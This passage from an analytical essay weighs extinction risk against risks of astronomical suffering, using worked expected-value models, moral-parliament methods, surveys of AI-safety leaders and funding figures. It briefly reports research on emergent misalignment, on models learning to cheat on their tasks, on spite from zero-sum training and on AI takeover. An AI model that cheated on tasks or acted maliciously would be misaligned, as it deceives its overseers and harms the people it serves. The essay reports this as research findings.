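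The result then depends on how many disruptions a programme prevents for each extinction it prevents. Suppose w is 10 and q is 12 per cent, so survival is on average slightly worse than an empty future, and a programme lowers the probability of extinction from 10 to 9.9 per cent. To break even, it must also lower q by about 0.003 percentage points. If each disruption would have raised the chance of a bad future by one percentage point, the programme must prevent about three disruptions per extinction to do this. It is clearly good if it prevents a hundred per extinction, and slightly harmful if it prevents only one.

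Rozendal describes both possibilities without choosing between them. Smaller disasters are usually more common than bigger ones, as with storms and hurricanes, which suggests a high ratio. But if civilisation is fragile, shocks may tend to either do very little or cause its collapse, which suggests a lower one. Rozendal also criticises Gloor for overlooking disruption. Gloor's 2021 update of his essay does count gains in global stability, but he considers them too small to change his conclusion.

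Rozendal's argument doesn't support refuges. A bunker doesn't stop a pandemic from wrecking governments and starting wars. It helps only once almost everyone else is dead, and the survivors then have to rebuild under the conditions that worry Gloor most. He would consider a measure harmful on suffering-focused views if its only effect were to make recovery more likely. Emergency food is harder to judge, because it might help a larger population recover sooner rather than determine whether humanity recovers or goes extinct.

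All of this matters much less on the symmetric view, because a refuge would do net harm only if about half or more of the futures it rescues were bad.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

Some measures prevent extinction by giving one authority enough power to stop anyone else from causing it. If small groups could make a virus that kills everyone, a government might want to watch every laboratory in the world, and perhaps every home. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a world government that makes the future only 5 per cent less valuable, but one that became permanently cruel would do far more damage.

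Rozendal describes how such a regime might become permanent. Advanced surveillance would make resistance very hard to organise. If rulers could also engineer new minds, biological or digital, they could avoid creating any that might rebel. If they then wanted to expand into space, the result could be much worse than lost potential.

In the example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, the government uses surveillance to remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction. With a bad share of 2 per cent, x* is 0.48 percentage points on the symmetric view and 0.07 at w = 10. Surveillance would therefore do net harm if its chance of turning a good future into a hellish one were above about 1 in 200 on the symmetric view, or about 1 in 1,400 at w = 10.

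The case for surveillance is much stronger if the risk of extinction is greater. If surveillance removed a 20 per cent risk, someone with a symmetric view could accept a rise of nearly ten percentage points in the share of surviving futures that are bad. Supporters therefore need to show that the threat is large and that weaker measures wouldn't work. Critics need to estimate how likely a government with these powers is to become a lasting tyranny. Governments have abused emergency powers before, but there has never been a worldwide dictatorship, so nobody knows how long one would last without foreign rivals.

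Refusing surveillance also carries a risk of tyranny, because a disaster that surveillance would have prevented could bring authoritarian rulers to power, and they could impose harsher surveillance. How much a surveillance system raises the share of surviving futures that are bad may depend on how easily people can end the system. A treaty that allows laboratory inspections and expires after ten years would be much less useful to a future dictator than a permanent record of what everyone says and does.

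### Slowing AI development

Slowing AI should make both extinction and near misses less likely, because developers have less reason to rush a flawed system into use if they aren't racing each other. It doesn't require anyone to describe human values, though enforcing a slowdown might require a worldwide police force. Gloor supports buying time and considers work on AI policy especially valuable for suffering-focused views.

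The benefit of a delay depends on what people do with the time. If a ten-year delay ends with the same race between the same companies, both probabilities may stay about the same. If only careful developers slow down, less careful ones may take the lead, and d could be negative. A slowdown also leaves people to face pandemics and nuclear war for longer without any help advanced AI might have provided.

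If we are still on the rising side of Tomasik's curve, the extra years of ordinary alignment research that a slowdown allows could turn systems that would have been indifferent to people into near misses. Someone with a suffering-focused view should therefore care which research the slowdown makes possible, and should prefer work on corrigibility and on avoiding the worst outcomes. This risk isn't a good argument for hurrying, since a rushed system could be a near miss too.

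### Lowering the bad share directly

In his ethical analysis of suffering and extinction, Knutsson argues that measures against extinction should generally also reduce the risk of large-scale severe suffering, or at least not increase it. He bases this on the ethics of imposing risk. Driving dangerously fast to get an injured person to hospital may be justified, but doing so only to give someone more pleasure is not, because pedestrians would face a risk they hadn't agreed to for a benefit that relieves no harm. Similarly, he argues, the beings who would suffer in a bad far future can't consent to that risk, and they wouldn't be the same individuals who flourish in a good one.

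Read strictly, this rule requires any intervention that makes extinction less likely to also reduce the share of surviving futures that are bad. Otherwise, the higher chance of survival raises the overall probability of a bad future. If the probability of extinction falls from 10 to 8 per cent, a bad share of 2 per cent must fall by about 0.04 percentage points to keep that overall probability the same. A total utilitarian would find this far too strict, since it could rule out saving humanity from certain extinction because of a very small chance of a terrible future.

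Direct work on suffering risks avoids this difficulty by improving the futures in which humanity survives. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that is a side effect of large-scale projects, suffering that powerful beings cause on purpose, and suffering that arises without anyone's involvement. Protecting digital minds mostly addresses side effects, while restraining malevolent leaders and preventing conflict between AI systems mostly address deliberate harm.

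To reduce AI conflict, Gloor recommends research on bargaining and on how AI systems make decisions, so that they can reach agreements that benefit everyone instead of making threats. Others have less reason to blackmail an AI that reliably refuses to give in. But if some rivals make threats anyway and carry them out, refusing could lead to the suffering it was meant to prevent. Knutsson, who considers conflict perhaps the most important risk factor, suggests helping victims of wars of aggression defend themselves. This would help people who are suffering now and might discourage later wars between powers with far more dangerous technology.

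Malevolent leaders matter because technology could remove the limits on their cruelty. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure* mentions the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which punished members for dissent and "impure thoughts" with rituals amounting to torture. Its victims could at least die, but a ruler with advanced medicine or digital minds might keep victims alive indefinitely. Knutsson lists political reforms that would make it harder for people with psychopathic or sadistic traits to gain power, and the more controversial idea of genetic selection against those traits. Such reforms can be worthwhile whatever happens with AI, though screening leaders could become a way to exclude opponents.

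Digital minds need protection even if nobody wishes them harm. In his talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel points out that the first sentient AI systems might be unable to use language, so they could suffer without anybody noticing. He also describes an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a technician wants a digital copy of a woman to run a smart home. When she refuses, he speeds up time for her, so that she spends months in solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Her suffering matters to him only as a way to make her obey. Sotala and Gloor add that anxious or unhappy digital workers might be more productive than happy ones, in which case competition would favour making them suffer.

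Rules against needlessly creating minds that can suffer, or a duty to check systems for signs of suffering, could lower the share of surviving futures that are bad without much effect on extinction. But it is hard to know which signs to check for. If people gave rights to systems that feel nothing, they might make it harder to switch off a dangerous AI, which could raise the probability of extinction.

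Persuading people to care about a wider range of minds can also backfire, according to Tomasik. If an AI's goals were reversed, human concern for insects would lead it to torment insects too. Wider concern could add to suffering even without such a reversal. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so an AI might be able to simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. If it valued a cow at more than a twenty-eighth of a human, it could fill space with cows, and a mistake about what makes cows happy would then cause more suffering than the same mistake about people. Tomasik still thinks wider concern for suffering is useful, partly because it leads more people to study these problems, but he is less sure that anyone should try to write it into an AI's goals.

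## Moral uncertainty and cooperation between value systems

Whether a refuge or an alignment programme does more good than harm can depend on the suffering weight (w), and many people aren't sure which weight is right. Someone who thinks happiness and suffering probably count equally, but takes seriously the possibility that suffering counts a hundred times as much, still has to decide what to fund.

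### Averaging across views

The simplest method is to treat uncertainty about ethics like uncertainty about the weather, and take an average. Suppose a funder has 90 per cent credence (degree of belief) in w = 1 and 10 per cent in w = 100. The effective weight is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9.

If a bad future contains as much suffering as a good one contains happiness, the break-even share of bad futures (q*) is 1/(1 + 10.9), or about 8 per cent. So if 12 per cent of surviving futures are bad, this funder should think survival is worse than an empty future, despite being 90 per cent sure of a view on which survival is clearly better.

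The calculation assumes that a unit of happiness is worth the same on both views, so that they differ only on how bad suffering is. We could instead assume that suffering is equally bad on both views, and that happiness is worth a hundredth as much on the view with w = 100 as on the other. A unit of happiness is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901 on average, and the effective weight is 1/0.901, or about 1.1. A third option is to fix the difference in value between a good future and a bad one, so that the same amount is at stake on both views.

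| What has the same value on both views | Effective weight | q* |
|---|---|---|
| A unit of happiness | 10.9 | 8% |
| A unit of suffering | 1.1 | 47% |
| The difference between a good future and a bad one | 1.2 | 45% |

The credences are the same in every row. To lower q* to 8 per cent with the value of suffering fixed, the funder would need about 92 per cent credence in w = 100. The two views don't determine which row to use, because a suffering weight compares happiness with suffering within one view, not units across views. Magnus Vinding, who writes for the Center for Reducing Suffering, doubts that we can make even the comparison within a view. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, he argues that people who say happiness can "outweigh" suffering rarely explain in what sense.

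The choice of scale matters most when one of the views gives suffering absolute priority. If the value of happiness is fixed, a 1 per cent credence in w = 1,000,000 gives an effective weight of about 10,000 and a break-even share, q*, of 0.01 per cent. As w grows without limit, q* approaches zero for any nonzero credence, so a funder who gave strict negative utilitarianism any credence at all would have to act like a strict negative utilitarian. Fixing the value of suffering instead avoids this. A 10 per cent credence in the strict view then only lowers the average value of happiness to 0.9, and q* is again 47 per cent.

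Someone could also have a little credence in the opposite extreme, that the best lives are worth any amount of suffering. If the stakes are infinite on both views, their average is undefined.

### A moral parliament

A moral parliament does not require a common scale. The funder imagines an assembly in which each view has delegates in proportion to the funder's credence in it, so the view with w = 1 gets 90 of 100 seats and the view with w = 100 gets 10. The delegates then vote or bargain over the budget. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, has built an online version in which users fill the seats, choose among 19 hypothetical projects and pick a decision method. The organisation's supplement, *Metanormative Methods*, separates democratic methods, such as voting and bargaining, from non-democratic ones, such as following the most likely view.

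In the standard form of Nash bargaining, each side's gain is how much better it does than it would without a deal. The delegates raise each gain to the power of that side's share of the seats and choose the budget with the highest product. If the delegates for w = 100 multiplied all their values by a million, the product for every possible budget would grow by the same factor of about four, so claiming huge stakes wouldn't change the choice.

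Suppose the funder divides a budget between two programmes, and 2 per cent of surviving futures are bad. With the whole budget, the survival programme would shift one percentage point of probability from extinction to survival, with the same 2 per cent share of bad futures. The quality programme, with the whole budget, would shift 0.4 percentage points from bad survival to good survival. If good and bad futures again have size 100, the survival programme is worth 0.96 units at w = 1 and the quality programme 0.8. At w = 100, the survival programme is worth −1.02 units and the quality programme 40.4.

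| Method | Survival programme | Quality programme |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the likelier view | 100% | 0% |
| Average, with the value of happiness fixed | 0% | 100% |
| Average, with the value of suffering fixed | 100% | 0% |
| Each side spends its share of the budget | 90% | 10% |
| Nash bargaining, if no deal means no spending | 38% | 62% |

The ten delegates do well in the bargain because the other ninety lose very little when money goes to quality. But the result depends on the fallback, meaning what happens without a deal. If each side would otherwise spend its own share, any change from the 90/10 split makes one side worse off, so no deal can benefit both. A parliament stops any one view from dominating, but the funder has to choose a fallback instead of a scale, and that choice can matter just as much.

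Rethink Priorities used a 2019 survey to model the effective altruism community as a parliament. Utilitarians held two thirds of the seats, and a quarter of them were negative utilitarians, or about a sixth of all delegates. The delegates divided money among nine projects, three each for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Averaging across views concentrated the money on shrimp welfare and AI, which both have very large stakes on some views. Nash bargaining spread the money much more widely, as did letting each view spend its own share.

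This shows how much the method matters, but not how a parliament would divide money between survival and making surviving futures better, since none of the nine projects is dedicated to the second goal. Users could test this by adding projects and setting how much a view values creating good things compared with preventing bad ones, a setting that works much like w.

They would also have to separate outcomes that the tool combines. The tool gives each project a single number for the scale of its benefits if it succeeds. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that, for a project that prevents extinction, this number depends on whether the future would be long and happy or short and miserable. Raising the number tenfold for one such project made Nash bargaining favour that project in a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every view.

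The organisation addresses extinction and the quality of the future more directly in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024). It describes Muñoz Morán's models, in which the value of the future varies by a factor of up to 110 million depending on how population and risk change over time. Clatterbuck concludes that how humanity persists may matter more than whether it does, and says it is "a mistake" to equate extinction with the worst case, which might be a long and miserable AI dictatorship. But the models count people without measuring their wellbeing. If the future is bad, the factor of 110 million multiplies suffering, so the models show that the course of the future matters enormously but not whether survival is good.

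### Surviving first and deciding later

A person who can't settle on a weight may want to leave the decision to people who know more. Option value appeals to them because survivors could still call off space colonisation, or even decide not to continue, whereas extinction is permanent.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that this gives nearly every moral view some reason to prefer survival. But the option is valuable only if future people would decide better than we could. They would need good values, an accurate idea of what colonisation would be like, and enough unselfishness to resist strong economic incentives. They would also have to coordinate, because a single group could start colonisation even if everyone else had rejected it. They would need to meet all of these conditions, so a little progress on each isn't enough.

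In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, the value of the future has a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, and the option is worth 0.07. Assuming the possible values follow a bell curve centred on zero, the option would be worth about 0.22 if humanity always cancelled bad futures, about three times as much. They call the option's value "small" in one place and "fairly moderate" in another.

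Their main reason for discounting the chance that people will stop in time is that indifferent or malicious rulers would carry on. This matters most if a few futures contain most of the suffering. In the earlier example of 781 bad futures, the 625 mildest contain one unit of suffering each and the worst contains 10,000. If people stop in time in those 625, that removes 80 per cent of the bad futures but only 3 per cent of the suffering. At w = 10, with the average bad future as large as a good one, q* rises only from 9.1 to 9.4 per cent. If people stopped in the same share of futures, spread evenly across mild and terrible ones, q* would rise to 33 per cent.

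The forum post *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes the same point, that a dystopia whose inhabitants could reflect and coordinate well enough to end it probably wouldn't be so dystopian. Rozendal agrees in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from the master's thesis, but learned the arguments from people at the Effective Altruism Foundation, so this isn't an independent judgement.

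Brauner and Grosse-Holz have another argument for someone unsure whether human space colonisation would be good or bad. They imagine Ana, who expects it to be bad, and Chris, who expects it to be good. If humans die out, another civilisation may colonise space instead, and its values would probably be further from ours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human colonisation is worth −10 to Ana and 10 to Chris, and that extinction brings a 50 per cent chance of a replacement worth −20 to her and 5 to him. Survival then makes no difference for Ana, since extinction also has an expected value of −10, but it gains 7.5 for Chris. Someone halfway between them, who would have been neutral about survival without a replacement, now values it at 3.75. This shift depends entirely on the assumption that the replacement is worse, since the average would stay at zero if it were just like us.

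### Why suffering-focused writers reject raising extinction risk

Suffering-focused writers deny that people who think survival is bad in expectation should try to make extinction more likely. Most of their reasons don't require any doubt about their own values.

One reason is that attempts to cause extinction would be far more likely to fail than to succeed, and failed attempts could leave behind wars, hatred and authoritarian governments. This matters even to a strict negative utilitarian, who wants to minimise the overall probability of a suffering future. If the probability of extinction is 10 per cent and 2 per cent of futures without extinction are bad, that overall probability is 1.8 per cent. Raising the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would lower it by only 0.002 points. Turning one in 45,000 surviving futures from good to bad would cancel that reduction.

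A strict view also does not justify ignoring small risks like this. Vinding (2022), in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, compares helping a billion small beings, each with a 10 per cent chance of being able to suffer extremely, with helping a million larger ones, each with a 51 per cent chance. The small beings come first because the expected number with this capacity is about 200 times as large. By the same reasoning, a small chance that an attempt leads to extreme suffering counts in full.

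Hostility could bring about the outcomes these writers fear most. Vinding (2020) argues in *Why altruists should be cooperative* that the most worrying s-risks are probably those in which powerful beings cause suffering on purpose, mostly out of conflict or animosity. If altruists antagonise other people, someone might take revenge on whatever the altruists care about, and most bystanders wouldn't care enough to protect it. Vinding adds that people avoid movements with a reputation for being uncooperative. Almost everyone agrees that the worst s-risks are worth preventing, so a group that endangered humanity would lose a great deal of potential support. This reason to cooperate also holds on a strict view, because preventing suffering takes allies.

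Tomasik makes a more general case for cooperation in *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014). He recommends helping people with other values when it takes little sacrifice, not seriously harming their values for a small benefit, and no longer helping them if they don't cooperate in return. People who deal with each other repeatedly usually do better by cooperating, and they remember who helped them. Causing human extinction would be about as serious a harm as anyone could do to most other value systems.

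This argument is weaker against somebody who expects to succeed, since extinction leaves nobody to retaliate. Tomasik advises against cheating in secret, a similar case, because one slip could ruin a reputation and because people show their intentions without noticing, though he admits there may be "a little bit of faith" in this. In a section of the same essay, Caspar Oesterheld suggests a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on getting caught. If the universe is large enough to contain many people who reason as we do but have different values, our cooperating makes it more likely that they cooperate too. That could matter even to a strict negative utilitarian, but it relies on a disputed decision theory and on those people existing.

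Moral uncertainty is the only reason to cooperate that fails completely for a person who is certain of a strict view. For someone with doubts, its force depends on how they handle the uncertainty. If the funder in the first example, who is 90 per cent sure of the symmetric view, averages the views with the value of happiness fixed, suffering gets a weight of 10.9 and the funder could conclude that extinction is better. In a moral parliament, 90 of the 100 delegates would oppose raising the risk of extinction. Tomasik says the case for cooperation doesn't rely on moral uncertainty. That seems right, because otherwise it would be least persuasive to people who are certain of a strict view, and they are the ones who most need persuading.

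None of the practical reasons applies to Smart's ruler, whose weapon is certain to kill everyone painlessly. A strict negative utilitarian could condemn its use only by adding a separate rule against killing. Vinding points out that people who give extreme suffering absolute priority over mild suffering can give similar priority to preventing premature deaths or violations of rights. Someone who rejects all such additions has no answer to Smart, but the practical reasons still apply to them because they don't have such a weapon.

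These arguments imply that it is wrong to raise the risk of extinction, but not that anyone must pay to lower it. Declining to fund a refuge does far less harm than carrying out an attack.

### A trade between the two sides

Tomasik proposes a compromise on space colonisation. People mainly concerned with suffering would accept that others want to colonise space, as long as the others work harder to reduce the suffering it would cause. People who want colonisation would put more effort into making it humane and well governed, and less into making it more likely.

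Both sides can gain from such a deal without changing their minds. Suppose a symmetric funder (w = 1) and a suffering-focused funder (w = 100) have equal budgets. Each can pay for the quality programme described above, but the symmetric funder slightly prefers the survival programme, and the suffering-focused funder prefers a peaceful campaign against colonisation. The campaign would cut the chance of a bad future by half a percentage point and the chance of a good one by five points, replacing both with a small future on Earth worth roughly zero. It is therefore worth −4.5 units at w = 1 and 45 at w = 100. Each cell shows the total value to the symmetric funder, followed by the total value to the suffering-focused one.

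| | Suffering-focused funder pays for the campaign | Suffering-focused funder pays for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric funder pays for survival | −3.5 and 44.0 | 1.8 and 39.4 |
| Symmetric funder pays for quality | −3.7 and 85.4 | 1.6 and 80.8 |

Each funder does better by funding their own favourite programme, whatever the other does. If both do this, they get −3.5 and 44.0, but both would do better by paying for quality, which would give them 1.6 and 80.8. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The two funders need a reason to trust each other, such as a binding agreement or the prospect of working together again next year.

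The suffering-focused funder gives up 4.6 units by dropping the campaign. This loss is harder to accept on a strict suffering-focused view, because even a well-run galactic civilisation would almost certainly contain some extreme suffering. A funder with that view still gains if the extra work on quality prevents more suffering than the campaign would have.

The symmetric funder gives up only 0.16 units of long-run value, but this figure leaves out people alive now. Without the survival programme, the probability of extinction stays at 10 per cent instead of falling to 9. With eight billion people alive, that difference amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and many people with a symmetric view would refuse the deal for that reason alone. They could more easily accept a deal in which both sides favour work that lowers the bad share without raising the probability of extinction, and the symmetric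 funder keeps paying for the best survival programmes. Alignment research designed to avoid the worst outcomes should suit both sides, because it probably also makes extinction less likely.

The terms also depend on what each side would do without a deal. Giving a group better terms because it threatens to make extinction more likely would encourage more threats, so neither side should count dropping such a threat as a concession. Tomasik adds that it is often hard to tell a concession from something the other side would have done anyway. Most suffering-focused writers already have their own reasons to reject raising extinction risk and already prefer to work on quality, so a symmetric funder may wonder what their money would change. Dropping opposition to space colonisation would be a concession only from people who would otherwise have campaigned against it.

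## Whether separating the outcomes would change what gets funded

A merged probability can hide information without changing anyone's decision. A direct test would show some funders a merged figure and others separate figures for extinction and mass suffering, then have each funder divide a budget of the same size. Without such a test, the best evidence is what people with influence over funding say they want, and where the money and staff go.

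### What leaders in the field wanted in 2026

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk. In February 2026 its organisers surveyed the attendees, 59 of whom agreed to make their answers public. Their median probability for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25 per cent, the mean was 34 per cent, and individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent.

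The respondents' comments show that they understood the question differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like us were around.

Despite the merged question, respondents distinguished between risks when asked about resources. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the average was +0.78 for work on AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, +0.51 for work on better futures, and −0.14 for work on takeover by misaligned AI. The negative score came almost entirely from people who expect AI that can do nearly all jobs to arrive after 2032, while those who expect it sooner leaned towards more resources.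 A merged probability doesn't include timing, so these respondents were clearly using more than their answer to the merged question.

Concern about suffering is hard to identify in these results. It could fall under "better futures", where one respondent said they put digital sentience, but someone who wanted a freer or more ambitious civilisation would have given the same answer.

One critic called the survey an echo chamber because the organisers had invited people partly for their outlook and recommended memos arguing for more work on human takeover before polling them. The critic guessed that the attendees represent about 30 per cent of thinking in the field. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent. The critic also found the question ambiguous. People who imagined dividing a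 fixed budget had to score something below zero, while people who imagined a growing budget could ask for more of everything. The −0.14 may therefore only mean that misaligned takeover already gets a large share.

MacAskill ran a separate poll at the Summit, which he reported in a comment on Hutchinson's post. He asked people to rank nine areas for a highly capable person who could work on any of them. He got only 16 responses and warned that they were probably not representative. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned power-seeking AI second. Biorisk was fifth, AI wellbeing and rights seventh, and space governance last. Mass suffering wasn't on the list. Misaligned AI did better here than in the larger survey, which suggests that the results depend a good deal on the question and on who answers it.

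### Whether suffering explains the move away from extinction

Hutchinson has noticed the same trend among longtermists, who give great weight to the far future. She says that ten years ago they mostly tried to prevent events that would kill everyone, but now they more often work on risks that would leave humans alive, such as extreme concentration of power.

She attributes the shift partly to developments in AI and politics. Current AI systems understand human requests fairly well, so totally alien goals seem less likely than they once did. Progress has been slow enough for ambitious people to plan how they would control a superintelligent system, but perhaps too fast for governments to adapt. She also thinks US governance is in a worse state than people might have expected by now. She suspects that some of the shift has social causes, since people outside the movement also worry about concentration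 of power.

None of this mentions suffering. When Rendall suggested in a comment that growing concern about s-risks might be part of the explanation, Hutchinson doubted it, because she thinks the strongest arguments that s-risks are plausible are about AI alignment, not humans holding power. More concern about s-risks therefore wouldn't push people towards work on human takeover. She may underrate what a cruel ruler could do with advanced technology, but her reply fits the Summit survey, where attendees wanted much more work on human takeover and slightly less on misaligned AI.

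The trend is some evidence that splitting up a broad risk can change priorities. Once people treat human takeover as a separate risk, they can see how little work it gets. But if Hutchinson's explanations are right, the main cause was a change in the world, and people would have moved towards this work whatever questions the surveys had included. The trend also shows that interest can move away from extinction without moving towards suffering.

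### What people argued in the debate week

Suffering was much more prominent in the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, held from 17 to 23 March 2025. Users voted on whether an extra person or grant would do more good by preventing "our extinction" or by improving the futures in which we survive. Those who explained their votes in the *Discussion Thread* were spread across the whole scale. Kenneth Diao cast the second-strongest possible vote for improving futures, William Kiely fairly strongly favored preventing extinction, and David Mathers wrote that he had no idea. Voters understood "our extinction" in incompatible ways, so a count of the two sides would be hard to interpret.

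Several people who favoured improving the future were thinking of suffering. Charlie Harrison worried that we might treat digital minds as we treat livestock. John Salter thought the far future was negative on average, so preventing extinction would multiply the harm. Michael St Jules argued that creating future beings has no value for their own sake. On this view, preventing extinction benefits only the billions of people who would otherwise die, while improving the future could benefit astronomical numbers of later beings.

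On the other side, people usually objected that nobody knows how to improve the far future. Buck thought improving good futures was probably more important than preventing extinction, but much less tractable. Another voter said extinction is one of very few events whose effects would predictably last. Toby Tremlett, who ran the discussion, was also uneasy about shaping the future in any particular way, because ideals he would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to him now. He thought preventing extinction was good on most moral views, and hadn't seen another goal with such wide support.

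A separate estimate for suffering futures wouldn't have addressed these people's objection, because they could accept a figure of 10 per cent and still see nothing useful to fund.

In the week's written symposium, MacAskill gave a different reason to favour better futures: work to prevent extinction will attract money from elsewhere. The US government values preventing a death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 0.1 per cent chance that everyone in the country dies is worth more than $1 trillion. MacAskill doesn't expect anyone to spend that much, but he expects some of that demand to appear as the dangers become more obvious. He sees hardly any comparable demand for work on what happens outside our solar system. One reader objected that officials designed the $10 million figure for far smaller decisions. Even if the $1 trillion estimate is wrong for that reason, the comparison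 with better futures still holds, because people have an ordinary reason to pay for their own survival.

### Money and staff

A 2025 estimate puts the AI safety field at about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers, about 600 of them in technical research. The Center on Long-Term Risk had an average of 17 staff in 2024. The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) has seven people, equivalent to about five full-time workers. Together, the two have about 22 workers, or one for every 50 in AI safety.

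The ratio is rough because not everyone in AI safety is trying to prevent extinction, the estimate may include some of the 22, and people elsewhere also work on digital minds or AI conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk has also lost staff since 2024. Still, the ratio would have to be far off for the two fields to be similar in size.

The budgets are small too. The Center on Long-Term Risk spent £2.36 million in 2024, according to its *Annual report and financial statements*, but more than 40 per cent went on premises, including one-off costs of leaving an office. It granted about £137,000 to outside researchers. The Center for Reducing Suffering has usually run on about $125,000 a year and expected to need at least $200,000 in 2026.

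Organisations are requesting more money for work on other non-extinction risks than for work on s-risks. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for $3.9 million to work on AI-enabled coups, digital rights and space governance, and to support other people in these areas. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) asked for $400,000. These are requests for additional money, not whole budgets, and research on digital rights could also reduce s-risks.

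But concentration of power is also a small field, even though human takeover has its own category in surveys and came top of MacAskill's poll. He guesses that AI safety gets ten to a hundred times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality. This counts against blaming merged probabilities for the neglect of s-risks. A separate estimate for suffering might draw attention to s-risks without bringing in much money.

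### Funders rarely start from a survey figure

The history of the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that survey results have little direct effect on budgets. Volunteers did all its work in 2013, and it spent $28,422 in 2014. According to its *Transparency* (2026) page, its institutional donors now include Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. People or organisations with close ties to the charity ("related parties") provided more than half of its income in 2023 and about a fifth in 2024. In 2023 a funding shortfall, rather than a new estimate of the risks, led it to cut its planned budget by 30 per cent, and some staff took voluntary pay cuts.

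A few committed donors can therefore affect funding more than expert forecasts do. Most of these donors presumably already know the difference between extinction and s-risks, and wouldn't change a grant because AI Impacts had asked about the two separately.

Surveys could still influence which options people consider. Someone who used MacAskill's ranking to choose a career would have seen nine areas and no mention of s-risks. A new donor or a government official with no specialists to consult is even more likely to start from a published list of risks. So if merging distorts priorities, it probably does so more by leaving s-risks off lists than by making experienced funders misread a percentage. This is plausible, but nothing in the surveys or accounts shows that such an omission has changed a budget.

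### Work that lowers both risks

jackva, a forum user, thought the debate week was a mistake because few interventions are "predictably differentiated" between extinction and the quality of the future. On this view, the public argument risked alienating people without helping anyone choose. Peter Wildeford made a similar point in the thread, noting that much policy work on catastrophic risk covers a wide range of threats. Hutchinson's examples are a pause in AI development and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, both of which could help against extinction and dictatorship.

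The Center on Long-Term Risk's own research is another example. The Center studies malicious AI because of s-risks, but a company that cares only about keeping its customers alive also has good reason to use the results. The Center's staff contributed to the discovery of emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to act maliciously in general. They also led work on inoculation prompting, a simple technique for steering what a model learns from such training. Anthropic found that the technique also prevents the misalignment that can follow when a model learns to cheat on its tasks.

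Even so, two projects can reduce both risks in very different proportions. Suppose the probability of extinction is 10 per cent, the bad share is 2 per cent, and good and bad futures are equally large. One alignment project lowers the probability of extinction by 1 percentage point. Another lowers it by 0.8 points and also lowers the bad share from 2 to 1.8 per cent.

| | Fall in merged probability | Gain at w = 1 | Gain at w = 10 |
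|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction falls by 1 point | 0.98 points | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Extinction falls by 0.8 points, bad share by 0.2 | 0.97 points | 1.13 | 2.62 |

A funder who had only the merged probability would see almost no difference between the two projects and might pick the first. The second is worth about a sixth more than the first on the symmetric view, and over three times as much at w = 10.

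Some of the Center's other research shows how such a difference could arise. The Center is investigating whether AI systems become spiteful when they train on games in which one player's gain is always another's loss. It is also drafting proposals for AI companies on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way AI systems bargain that leave every side at least as well off as before. Both projects concern harm from conflict. An ordinary alignment programme might never test for spite, because a system could kill everyone without being spiteful.

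Overlap is a good reason not to divide the field into two camps, but a much weaker reason for a funder to ignore the bad share when choosing between alignment projects.

### Risks that may be too small or too hard to reduce

S-risks might also be so unlikely, or so hard to influence, that the present budget would still be about right if they had a separate figure. Even people who worry about s-risks take seriously the possibility that they are too hard to influence. One voter in the debate week thought that preventing extinction was likely to be harmful, but voted cautiously, partly because researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk had written about how uncertain it is that anyone can improve the far future. The Center warns that many intuitive approaches can have unintended consequences, and part of its research tries to identify when its own interventions would make s-risks worse.

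Whether the risk is too small depends on the number that surveys leave out. As a crude comparison, suppose that 1,100 people work only on extinction from AI and 22 only on s-risks, and that a 1 per cent increase in staff would solve the same fraction of either problem. The probability of extinction stays at 10 per cent, and good and bad futures stay equally large. The table shows how much good an extra person on s-risks would do relative to an extra person on extinction.

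| Bad share | w = 1 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 127 |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 5 |

If the bad share is 2 per cent, the extra person should work on s-risks on the symmetric view, unless progress on them is at least 19 times harder. If the bad share is 0.1 per cent, that person should work on extinction by a slight margin, even if both problems are equally tractable. The sizes of these ratios are unreliable, since the staff numbers are rough and the same work often helps with both problems. But someone who dismisses s-risks as too improbable needs an estimate of the bad share, and a merged probability of 25 per cent is compatible with either share.

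Tractability is a stronger reason for caution. If an intervention is as likely to increase s-risks as to reduce them, a higher probability of suffering gives no reason to fund it. The higher probability would still be a reason to fund research into which interventions work, if that research could change what people do later. The Center on Long-Term Risk currently hopes to hire one person for this research.

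### Decisions that would change

Separate figures would matter most to a large AI safety funder that has no programme on s-risks. If the experts it trusts estimated the bad share at 2 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, it would have good reason to fund a few researchers, even on the symmetric view. A much larger programme would also require evidence that the work helps.

The figures could also change which alignment proposals get funded. A funder worried about outcomes that involve suffering could ask applicants how their system might fail, and pay for tests of spite or of behaviour in conflicts. A funder concerned only with extinction would have reason to fund such tests only if they also made a fatal takeover less likely.

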